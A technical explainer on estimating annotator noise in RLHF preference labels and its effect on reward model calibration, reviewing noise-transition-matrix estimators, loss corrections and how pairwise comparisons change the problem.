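# Estimating labeler noise to calibrate reward model confidence

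## Preference labels, reward models and what their confidence means

A reward model scores responses and is trained to give preferred responses higher scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model learns to write responses that score well. Some of these choices, which serve as training labels, are mistaken or inconsistent. They distort the scores and therefore the probabilities that developers use to judge how far to trust the reward model on a given pair.

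*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes a simple running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on responses from many language models. A person asked for the name of the South African president. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. A reward model trained on comparisons like this one receives the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not how close the decision was or the reason for it.

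### From a choice to a probability

The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that people prefer one response to another with a probability that depends only on the difference between their scores. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and Δ for the reward gap, here the score of the Ramaphosa answer minus the score of the Zuma answer. Then

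P(Ramaphosa answer preferred) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where σ is the logistic function. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(Δ), with Δ taken as the preferred response's score minus the other's, averaged over all comparisons. When the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A gap of 2 in favor of the Ramaphosa answer gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a gap of 2 the wrong way costs 2.13.

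For a single comparison, a larger reward gap Δ always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum at a finite gap. Similar comparisons in which people chose differently keep the gap finite. If a fraction p of people choose one kind of response over another, the average loss is −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ)). Its slope in Δ is σ(Δ) − p, so the minimum is where σ(Δ) = p. If 73% of people choose that kind of response, for example, the fitted gap is about 1. The reward model's confidence here means σ(Δ), which predicts how often people would choose the response, not the chance that the response is true or good.

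Adding 10 to every score would not change the loss. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons identify only differences in reward, so even unlimited comparison data would not determine the overall level of the scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, sets the level by convention, giving human-written demonstrations an average score of zero. Labels also need not be independent of one another. In the same project, labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, and one misplaced response can put the same mistake into as many as eight of them.

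### Why a label may go against the majority

A labeler may choose differently from most people because the two responses are close in quality, because the labeler wasn't paying attention, or because the labeler values different things.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for disagreement between labelers when two responses have similar rewards. At a reward gap of 0.4, it predicts that 40% of labels will go against the majority even if no labeler makes an error. The reward model learns from these minority labels that the gap is small, so deleting them would widen the fitted gap and make the model overconfident. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project, provides some practical evidence for keeping doubtful labels. Labelers compared summaries and stated how sure they were. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but including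 them still worked better than leaving them out.

A slip is different because it can reverse a choice that was not close. The flip rate ε is the probability that the recorded preference is the reverse of the clean label, which is the label the annotator would have given without error. If 95% of clean labels for a pair favor one response and annotators slip 10% of the time, the recorded share favoring that response is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. The fitted gap then shrinks from 2.9 to 1.8, so the model still ranks the two responses in the same order but with less confidence.

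Differences of value or taste are common in preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. After setting aside cases with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In one example, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and neither choice looks like a mistake. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2.

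Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not annotator error. Their evidence against annotator error is weaker than their evidence for taste. They assigned causes by reading the response pairs, and their "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, such as hallucinations, that annotators missed or weighed differently. It doesn't cover annotators who clicked the wrong button. If an annotator misclicked on a pair whose responses differ in length, the disagreement would look just like a difference in taste.

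Some questions have more than one right answer. Malaysia's independence dates from 1957 if one means the Federation of Malaya, and from 1963 if one means the country that includes Sabah and Sarawak. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that a single reward target can erase a valid answer. In their study, three Malaysian participants judged each of 107 prompts and could accept any number of the three responses. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. This result is limited evidence for their argument, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting each response independently at random at that rate would have produced the same outcome on about 80% of prompts. The written justifications are better evidence because they appeal to recognizable local and historical frames.

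Of these contrary labels, slips are noise by any definition. Close calls are also random, but the Bradley-Terry model already includes that randomness. Differences of value are not random for a given person, though they look random once a dataset pools everyone's labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement in language data by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotator. It also separates systematic variation from random variation, on the grounds that a model can learn only the systematic part.

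Much of the literature defines noise more broadly. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, call a preference noisy when it disagrees with a gold reward model or a domain expert, and they put the share of such pairs at 20% to 40%. Their simulations include both random mistakes, which reverse any choice with a fixed probability, and close calls, which reverse choices more often when the gap between the two responses is small. At equal rates, the two did similar harm to the language models they trained. The distinction still matters for correction, because a method that treats every close call as a mistake will make the reward model more confident than people were.

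### What stands in for the clean label

Calling a label wrong presupposes a clean label to compare it with, but no dataset contains clean labels, so each study has to choose a substitute. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* compared its labelers' choices with those of its own researchers. On the subset with the most researcher labels, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so the researchers' choices were no more consistent than the labels they were meant to check. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead filters out logically inconsistent annotations as errors and uses "disagreement" only for cases where annotators give different grades but keep the same order. It has no term for cases where two careful annotators order a pair differently.

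The clean label also depends on the instructions annotators receive. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in five countries were told to follow their own opinion and not an external rubric. Each annotator's clean label is therefore the one they would choose with full attention, and disagreement from most other annotators doesn't make it wrong.

Some labels may have no error-free version to recover, because the annotator had no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a PRISM annotator who rated the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They collected 44 cases in which one person had scored identical content at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no basis for a preference. In another 14, the annotator had probably built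 a preference on the spot, as with a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which can seem either balanced or evasive. Four looked like careless reading or confusion about the task. The sample is small, and the classification rests on the researchers' reading of each case.

### How often annotators agree

Published rates of agreement between labelers can be compared with the 50% expected if two people chose at random. For early RLHF work, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, quote 73% for general instructions and 76% for summarization. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 72.6% for the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% for a separate group who had taken no screening test. Agreement varies a good deal with difficulty. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed on about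 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed, which may be because discussion corrected mistakes or just because it produced conformity.

Agreement is not much higher in newer datasets. *TaP* (2025) found agreement of nearly 80% on 300 sampled pairs, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026), whose annotators used a rubric, found around 80% in a double-blind check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, so it can't be compared directly with a percentage. It also depends on which annotations are kept. The public release of HelpSteer2 excludes samples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues obtained 0.389 when they restored them.

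When two people disagree on a label, any of the causes of contrary labels could be responsible. Asking the same person twice removes most of the effect of differing values. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and they picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the other repeats may be ties rather than reversals, because the scale included "about the same", and with 75 comparisons the margin of error is roughly ten points either way. Still, labels are noisy if people repeat their own choices only about two times in three. Converting any of these rates into a flip rate requires further assumptions, because two people can also agree on a mistake.

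### Calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a model compares responses A and B in ten pairs, giving A a probability of 0.9 in five pairs and 0.6 in the other five. People choose A in four of the five 0.9 pairs and three of the five 0.6 pairs. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size. Here the gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if people chose A and 0 if they chose B. In this example it is 0.205.

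The Brier score and ECE measure different things, and a reward model can have a low ECE without distinguishing better responses from worse ones. A model that gave every pair 0.5 would have an ECE of zero, counted over both orders of each pair, but its Brier score would be 0.25, worse than the example's.

Counting both orders is necessary because preference datasets usually store the chosen response first. If one computes σ(Δ) only for the chosen response, the outcome is always 1. In the example, the ECE would rise from 0.05 to 0.37, and only a model that gave every chosen response a probability of 1 could reach zero. Shen and colleagues therefore enter each pair twice, once with the chosen response first and outcome 1, and once reversed with outcome 0. The 0.9 bin then again holds four successes and one failure, and the 0.1 bin holds one success and four failures. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison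 of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, does the same.

A harder problem is deciding which labels the frequencies should come from when the labels are noisy. In the earlier example of slips, a reward model with a confidence of 0.86 is perfectly calibrated to the recorded labels but underconfident by 0.09 against the clean ones. A held-out test set with the same slips cannot reveal the underconfidence.

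More data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, such as doubt about a kind of response that few comparisons cover. It would not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, such as chance variation in how people label a close call. A σ(Δ) near 0.5 may reflect either, which is why the methods in *RewardUQ* put an interval around each score.

### From the reward model to the policy

After fitting, the reward model takes the place of the annotators. The policy, which is the language model under training, writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. The policy maximizes the average of

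r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the model before this stage, and β sets the price of moving away from it. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that moves too far can reach overoptimization, the point at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. Scores enter this sum as amounts. A flip rate that shrinks every gap therefore strengthens the penalty relative to the reward, even if it leaves every ranking as it was.

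Research on classification has long dealt with wrong labels, often by estimating a noise transition matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each clean label. The matrix is then used to correct training. It is unclear whether these methods work when the label is a choice between two responses, because a labeler's mistake and a close call look the same in the data. Flip rates may also vary by pair and annotator, and comparisons alone may not be enough to estimate that variation. Where correction is possible, it is also unclear whether it brings σ(Δ) closer to the clean frequencies, helps a developer choose which comparisons to label next, or lets a policy train longer before overoptimization sets in.

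## How noise rates are estimated in ordinary classification

Most research on noisy labels concerns tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Suppose annotators give a negative label to a clean positive review with probability μ, and a positive label to a clean negative one with probability ν. The noise transition matrix sets these rates out:

| | Recorded positive | Recorded negative |
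|---|---|---|
| Clean positive | 1 − μ | μ |
| Clean negative | ν | 1 − ν |

Noise is class-conditional if the same μ and ν apply to every review of a class, whatever its text. Write c for the probability that a review's clean label is positive, and q for the probability that its recorded label is positive. A positive label can come from a clean positive that the annotator got right or from a clean negative that the annotator got wrong, so

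q = (1 − μ)c + ν(1 − c) = (1 − μ − ν)c + ν.

Noise squeezes clean probabilities, which can run from 0 to 1, into the range from ν to 1 − μ. With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, a review with c = 0.8 has q = 0.66. The earlier example of slips, where 95% became 86%, is the case μ = ν = 0.1. Solving for c gives

c = (q − ν) / (1 − μ − ν),

which here is 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.8. The inversion requires μ + ν to be below 1. At exactly 1, the recorded label has no connection with the clean one.

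Unequal noise rates also shift the decision threshold. A classifier that fits the recorded labels perfectly classifies a review as positive when q passes 0.5, which in this example happens only when c passes 0.57. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives this shift for any pair of rates. If the two rates are equal, the threshold stays at 0.5 and only the confidence is wrong.

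### Why recorded labels alone are not enough

A model trained on recorded labels estimates q. Suppose q runs from 0.1 for the most negative reviews to 0.8 for the most positive. Error rates of μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1 fit this range, with clean probabilities running from 0 to 1. Error rates of zero fit equally well, with clean probabilities running from 0.1 to 0.8, and so does any μ up to 0.2 combined with any ν up to 0.1. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, so the matrix is not identifiable from one recorded label per review. *Dual T* (2020) argues more generally that one can split the matrix into two factors and move one into the clean probabilities without changing any prediction about recorded labels.

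Every estimator therefore relies on something besides the recorded labels, which may be an assumption that the true labels of some examples are certain, a set of trusted labels, or several labels for effectively the same example.

### Examples whose class is certain

Anchor points are examples whose clean class is certain. A certainly positive review has c = 1 and therefore q = 1 − μ, and a certainly negative one has c = 0 and q = ν. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, used anchor points to estimate the matrix without any clean labels. They trained a network on the recorded labels, found the example with the highest predicted probability for each label, and used the network's predictions on those examples as estimates of the error rates. Because a single highest prediction may be an outlier, they used the 97th percentile instead in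 most experiments.

The method overestimates the error rates if no example is certain. Suppose the clearest reviews have clean probabilities of only 0.95 and 0.05. Then q runs from 0.135 to 0.765, and the estimates are μ = 0.235 and ν = 0.135. These estimates include some genuine ambiguity, so the correction overshoots, and the review with q = 0.66 gets a corrected probability of 0.83 instead of 0.80.

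VolMinNet, which learns the matrix and the classifier together, has the same weakness in the two-class case. *Do We Need to Penalize Variance of Losses* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2022) explains that its training favors a matrix with a small determinant. For two classes the determinant is 1 − μ − ν, so the method favors the largest error rates that still fit the data, which are the rates one would estimate from anchor points.

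Estimating noise rates from anchor points also requires accurate probabilities from the network, and networks trained on noisy labels are often overconfident. If the network gives the clearest positive review 0.95 and the clearest negative one 0.02, the estimates are μ = 0.05 and ν = 0.02 instead of the true 0.2 and 0.1.

*Dual T* proposes the dual-T estimator, which adds a second step. It uses the anchor-point figures only to link clean classes to the network's predicted classes, then counts the recorded labels within each predicted class. Suppose 79% of predicted positives and 11% of predicted negatives have positive labels. Combining the two steps gives the probability of a positive label as 0.95 × 0.79 + 0.05 × 0.11 = 0.756 for a clean positive and 0.02 × 0.79 + 0.98 × 0.11 = 0.124 for a clean negative. The estimates are now μ = 0.24 and ν = 0.12, much closer to the true values.

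The chaining is valid only if the recorded label does not depend on the clean class once the predicted class is known. The proof that dual-T improves on plain anchor points also requires the network's probabilities to be less accurate than its predicted classes. If the network had output the correct values of 0.8 and 0.1, the same counts would have given μ = 0.35, because the calculation would have applied the noise twice.

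*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of near-certain examples instead of a single anchor. The method splits the data in two and trains a classifier on the first part to tell recorded positives from everything else. On the second part, it accepts only the highest-scoring reviews, choosing the cutoff that gives the greatest share of positive labels while still accepting some minimum number of reviews. The share of negative labels in the accepted group is the estimate of μ. Doing the same for negatives gives ν. The classifier only has to rank reviews well, which is easier than getting their probabilities right.

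For a group chosen independently of the labels used in the count, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the estimated rate is at most

2(R + S) / (1 − μ − ν) + √(2 log(2/δ) / m).

Here m is the number of accepted reviews. R is the smallest share of reviews from the wrong class that any rule could achieve while accepting enough reviews, and S is how far the learned rule falls short of the best one. If R + S is 0.02, m is 1,000 and δ is 0.05, the bound in the running example is 0.06 + 0.09, or about 0.14. An estimate of 0.2 would then be compatible with a true rate from 0.06 to 0.34.

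Choosing the cutoff with the same labels used for the count greatly weakens the guarantee. With 1,000 reviews accepted out of 10,000, the sampling term for the cutoff algorithm is about 4, so it doesn't constrain a rate that cannot exceed 1. A second algorithm trains one classifier for each of several penalties on rejecting a review, then picks one of the classifiers. With 100 penalties, its sampling term is about 0.13.

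The guarantee is more useful for showing how fast the error shrinks as data grows. Quadrupling the number of accepted reviews halves the sampling term. The anchor-point method has to estimate a probability at a single point, which in the worst case gets much harder as the number of features grows. With ten features and modest smoothness, halving the error can take about 4,000 times as much data. In experiments on handwritten digits and a dataset of letters, the new estimators' error kept falling as data grew, while the anchor-point method's error levelled off. If no group of reviews is nearly certain, however, R and the error both stay above zero.

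Confident learning is a more direct way of counting. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced it along with Cleanlab, an open-source package. Cross-validation first gives each review a predicted probability from a model that was not trained on it. The threshold for each class is the average predicted probability of that class among reviews with that label. A review counts as a clean positive if its probability of being positive reaches the positive threshold, and likewise for negatives. If it reaches both thresholds, it is assigned to the class with the larger probability, and if it reaches neither, it is not counted.

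Suppose that 520 of 1,000 reviews have positive labels and 480 have negative ones, and that 750 of them reach a threshold:

| | Counted as clean positive | Counted as clean negative |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positive | 360 | 30 |
| Recorded negative | 90 | 270 |

Scaling the rows back up to totals of 520 and 480 gives 480 and 40 in the first row, and 120 and 360 in the second. Of the 600 estimated clean positives, 120 have negative labels, so μ = 0.2. Of the 400 estimated clean negatives, 40 have positive labels, so ν = 0.1.

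The simplest proof that this works requires the predicted probabilities to depend only on a review's clean class. Northcutt and colleagues extend it to imperfect predictions, provided the errors do not push a review across a threshold. Neither version allows for inherently ambiguous reviews. A review with c = 0.5 will usually not be counted. One with c = 0.95 may count as a clean positive, in which case the one in twenty clean labels that are negative will look like annotator errors. On ImageNet, a large image collection, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile", the parent class, which is arguably as much a fault of the list of classes as of the annotators.

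### A small set of trusted labels

A developer who can pay for careful relabeling needs fewer assumptions. If experts identify 100 truly positive examples and 20 of them had been labeled negative, μ is about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.04. Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix this way for Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs, 50,000 of which had both a noisy label and a curated one.

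*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) introduces gold loss correction (GLC), which works even if the trusted examples have no noisy labels. A network trained on the noisy data predicts the noisy label of each trusted example. Averaging these predictions over the trusted positives gives the first row of the noise matrix, and averaging over the trusted negatives gives the second. The final classifier is trained with a corrected loss on the noisy data and an ordinary loss on the trusted data.

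The average is steadier than a prediction at one anchor point, but the trusted labels must be correct and representative. Ambiguous reviews can also distort this estimate. In the running example, a review with c = 0.5 has q = 0.45, so if its trusted label is positive, it contributes an apparent error rate of 0.55. Comparing two actual labels for the same example, as with Clothing1M, avoids this problem.

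### Agreement among near neighbors

Several labels for the same example can identify the matrix without trusted labels or anchor points, if the errors are independent. Models of individual annotators, such as Dawid-Skene, use labels from different people. Most classification datasets have only one label per example, so *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) also uses the labels of the example's two nearest neighbors in a network's internal representation. The method, high-order consensus (HOC), works if an example and its two neighbors share a clean class, a condition called clusterability, and if the errors in their labels are independent.

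Let p be the share of reviews whose clean label is positive. The chances of a positive label on the review itself, on the review and its nearest neighbor, and on all three are

m₁ = p(1 − μ) + (1 − p)ν,
m₂ = p(1 − μ)² + (1 − p)ν²,
m₃ = p(1 − μ)³ + (1 − p)ν³.

Suppose that among 10,000 reviews, 5,200 have a positive label, 3,880 have one along with their nearest neighbor, and 3,076 have one along with both neighbors. Then m₁ = 0.52, m₂ = 0.388 and m₃ = 0.3076. With two classes the equations have a direct solution, in which 1 − μ and ν are the two roots of x² − sx + t = 0, where

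s = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) = 0.1058 / 0.1176 = 0.9,
t = s·m₁ − m₂ = 0.08.

The roots are 0.8 and 0.1. If labels are right more often than chance, the larger root is 1 − μ, which gives μ = 0.2, ν = 0.1 and p = 0.6. If a model trained on the recorded labels gives a new review a 0.66 chance of a positive label, the corrected prediction is (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.8. HOC handles any number of classes by searching numerically for the matrix that best fits all the patterns of agreement.

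Two labels would not have been enough, because rates of μ = 0.137 and ν = 0.177, with p = 0.5, also produce 5,200 single positives and 3,880 pairs, but would correct 0.66 to only 0.70. The number of triples distinguishes the two solutions, since the second would produce about 3,240. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) uses a theorem of Kruskal's to prove that, in general, three informative labels suffice if they are independent of one another given the clean label.

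HOC fails when neighbors belong to different true classes, because their labels then disagree even when they are correct. Zhu and colleagues found that 99.99% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, shared a class with both neighbors when the features came from a network trained on clean labels. When 40% of the training labels were wrong, the share fell to 78–80% on CIFAR-10 and 65–68% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

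Noise rates are harder to estimate for text than for images. Zhu, Wang and Liu (2022) tested confident learning, HOC and an anchor-based method in *Beyond Images*, using text and tabular data with an average noise rate of about 0.3. The average error in the entries of the estimated noise matrix was around 0.1 or more on most datasets, compared with about 0.05 on CIFAR-10. With two classes, filling in 0.5 for every entry would have given an error of 0.2. They attribute the errors to features that carry little information, such as very common words, and they improved HOC by giving those features less weight. There is also fairly little evidence on text. Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) counted over 50 papers on label errors in *AQuA*, but fewer than 15 studies that used text.

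### Noise that depends on the example

If the error rates vary from one example to the next, each example x has its own equation:

q(x) = (1 − μ(x) − ν(x)) c(x) + ν(x).

Recorded labels can at best determine q(x), but the right-hand side has three unknowns. A q(x) of 0.66 could result from c = 0.8 with the error rates used so far, c = 0.66 with no errors, or c = 1 with annotators wrong 34% of the time. An anchor point determines the error rates everywhere under class-conditional noise, but here it determines them only at that point, so the matrix is generally not identifiable without further information.

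Repeated labeling can provide further information. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces an earlier proof that three informative, independent labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify a matrix that depends on the example. All three must be attempts at the same clean label. The proof also assumes unlimited data. In practice, three labels for one review give very little information about its error rates, so an estimator still has to pool these sets of three across reviews with similar rates.

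Another option is to assume that similar examples have the same error rates. Zhu and colleagues applied HOC separately to 300 neighborhoods of CIFAR-10, each with 250 images around a center. When 60% of labels were wrong in a way that depended on the image, test accuracy was 77.4% with local matrices and 70.7% with one global matrix. On CIFAR-100 the local matrices did worse than the global one, at 49.8% compared with 53.0%. A matrix for 100 classes has 10,000 entries, and each neighborhood had only 10,000 images to estimate them from.

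### Forward and backward correction

Once the matrix is known, the simplest way to use it is to apply its inverse to the model's predictions after training. This can produce impossible probabilities. In the running example, a prediction of 0.85 becomes 1.07. Forward correction avoids this by putting the transition equation inside the loss. The network outputs c, the equation turns c into q, and the loss is −log q for a recorded positive and −log(1 − q) for a recorded negative.

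With unlimited data, the average loss is lowest when q equals the true probability of a positive label. Only one value of c, the clean probability, gives that q. Patrini and colleagues prove this for any number of classes, provided the matrix is invertible and the network is flexible enough. But their proof applies only to the minimum of the average loss, and a network trained on limited data can still memorize individual labels.

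*Label Noise* (2023), a follow-up on forward correction, mainly argues that noise limits how low a model's average loss on new data can go. For certain positives in the running example, the minimum is 0.50, but a network that memorized every training label would reach a training loss of about 0.20. The paper therefore proposes keeping the training loss from falling below the minimum.

Backward correction changes the loss instead of the prediction. Write ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ for the ordinary losses when the label is positive and negative, and L₊ and L₋ for the corrected ones. The corrected losses should average out to the ordinary loss for the clean label:

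(1 − μ)L₊ + μL₋ = ℓ₊ for a clean positive,
νL₊ + (1 − ν)L₋ = ℓ₋ for a clean negative.

Solving the two equations gives the formula of Natarajan and colleagues:

L₊ = [(1 − ν)ℓ₊ − μℓ₋] / (1 − μ − ν),
L₋ = [(1 − μ)ℓ₋ − νℓ₊] / (1 − μ − ν).

If the model gives a clean positive c = 0.9, then ℓ₊ = 0.11 and ℓ₋ = 2.30, and the corrected losses are L₊ = −0.52 and L₋ = 2.62. Annotators label this example positive 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.52) + 0.2 × 2.62 = 0.11, the same as the loss on the clean label. This equality holds for every prediction, which is why the correction is called unbiased.

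Unbiasedness comes at the price of a more variable loss. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

L₋ − L₊ = (ℓ₋ − ℓ₊) / (1 − μ − ν).

A flipped label now changes the loss by 3.14 instead of 2.20. The standard deviation due to the labels grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − μ − ν), which is 1.4 here, and the variance grows by the square of that factor. If both error rates were 0.4, the standard deviation would grow fivefold. Natarajan and colleagues prove a bound on the trained classifier's error that contains the same factor.

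The corrected loss can also be negative. With a logarithmic loss it has no lower limit, because as c approaches 1 on a recorded positive, ℓ₋ grows without bound and drives L₊ toward negative infinity. A network flexible enough to fit each label separately can therefore keep lowering its training loss by making its predictions more extreme.

Lin and colleagues found that increasing the variance of losses across examples worked better than reducing it. Their training objective subtracts a small multiple of this variance, which gives less weight to examples with large losses. Networks tend to learn easy examples first, so examples with large losses often have wrong labels, though they can also be hard but correctly labeled.

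Patrini and colleagues compared the two corrections using the true matrix and one estimated from anchor points. They treated the original benchmark labels as clean and flipped some of them at known rates. In the IMDB film reviews, they flipped 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other. In the image datasets, they flipped 60% of the labels in the affected classes. The table gives the percentage of test examples classified correctly.

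| Task | No correction | Forward, true matrix | Forward, estimated | Backward, true matrix | Backward, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, simple network | 58.1 | 80.9 | 73.0 | 82.1 | 77.0 |
| IMDB, recurrent network | 71.4 | 84.7 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 32-layer network | 53.6 | 87.6 | 77.6 | 74.3 | 66.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 | 36.8 | 18.5 |

With the true noise matrix, forward correction did far better than backward correction on images, while the two were close on reviews. The image results come from single runs, but the gaps are large. On CIFAR-100, forward correction gave no benefit with the estimated matrix, so the problem there was the estimate, not the correction. Accuracy with two classes depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls, so the good results on reviews don't show whether the corrected probabilities were right.

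## What changes when the label is a comparison

The noise transition matrix gives each class its own error rate, which suits film reviews because a review is positive or negative in itself. The matrix fits preference labels less well because their two values, "first response preferred" and "second response preferred", depend on the order in which the responses happen to appear. People also often disagree about a pair of responses when nobody has made a mistake, which makes the near-certain examples that most estimators rely on harder to find.

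### Swapping the responses swaps the label

In the PRISM comparison about the South African president, the person chose the Ramaphosa answer. The same choice is labeled "first preferred" if that answer is listed first and "second preferred" if the Zuma answer is. Pairs labeled "first preferred" therefore have only the position of the chosen answer in common, and annotators have no reason to make mistakes more often on them than on other pairs, unless the position itself affects their choices.

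Researchers call such an effect position bias. Suppose annotators choose the worse response 5% of the time when the better one comes first, and 15% of the time when it comes second. In the earlier notation, μ = 0.05 and ν = 0.15. If the order is random, the better response comes first in half the pairs, so the share of labels favoring the first response is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.55. The excess over one half equals (ν − μ)/2, so a developer who has kept the original order can measure the difference between the two rates by counting these labels. The count doesn't determine the rates themselves, since 0.20 and 0.30 would also give 0.55.

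A reward model cannot reproduce position bias because it scores each response separately. Swapping the responses therefore turns a gap of Δ into −Δ, a property that Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) call anti-symmetry in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The bias affects the reward model only by adding label errors. When the order is random, each pair is equally likely to have the 5% or the 15% flip rate, so its overall flip rate is 10%. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, describes shuffling the two responses at random before human evaluators see them. Shuffling doesn't prevent mistakes, but it stops any response from benefiting from its position.

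*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a preference can also be defined on an unordered pair, as the share of comparisons between two responses to the same prompt that a given response wins. If one response has 30 wins and the other has 10, the first has a preference of 0.75. This definition has no classes, so the noise can't depend on class and is described only by the flip rate ε, which may or may not vary from pair to pair.

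### When two error rates reduce to one

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, argue that unequal error rates are never a separate problem for reward models. Let p be the share of pairs in which the first response is better. Their Lemma 1 holds that training with error rates μ and ν is equivalent to training with a single flip rate of

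pμ + (1 − p)ν.

In their example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs. Annotators never err on those pairs and err half the time on the rest, so the single error rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

We can toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two responses and reverse the label. Each swap changes the sign of both the reward gap and the label, so the loss stays the same. After the swaps, half the clean labels are "first preferred", and the two error rates are equal because each now mixes the original μ and ν in the same proportions. Nishimori and colleagues use the lemma to justify training with symmetric losses, because a constant flip rate does not change which of two reward models has the lower expected symmetric loss.

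A good test is one of the intended cases, an annotator who favors GPT-4's responses over an older model's regardless of quality. Suppose model A's response always comes first and is better in 40% of pairs. The annotator never errs when A is better, but picks A 45% of the time when B is better. The lemma gives a single flip rate of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. We can compare two crude reward models, one that always scores A higher and one that always scores B higher, by how often each scores the worse response higher. This is the 0-1 loss, one of the symmetric losses.

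| Reward model | Error on clean labels | Error on recorded labels | Error if every label flipped at 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favors A | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Always favors B | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Favoring B is better on clean labels. A constant flip rate of 0.27 would narrow the difference but keep the order. The recorded labels reverse the order because the annotator chose A in 0.40 + 0.27 = 0.67 of pairs, so the lemma fails in the kind of case that motivated it.

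The proof, which is in an appendix, has a gap in the step after the swaps. That step computes the error rate averaged over all pairs, which is 0.27 in both positions, but the guarantee for symmetric losses requires the same rate on every pair. Swapping responses doesn't change who wrote them, so the rate is still 0 wherever A is better and 0.45 wherever B is. For the lemma to hold, the probability p that the better response comes first must be the same for every pair, regardless of which response is better. Each pair then has a flip rate of pμ + (1 − p)ν. Random order meets this condition with p = 0.5, as long as μ and ν depend only on position. The example violates it because the better response always comes first if A wrote it and never does if B wrote it.

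The paper doesn't test this step. One plot shows that the loss is the same before and after the swaps, but that is true for any kind of noise. The experiments flip labels at a single rate from the start.

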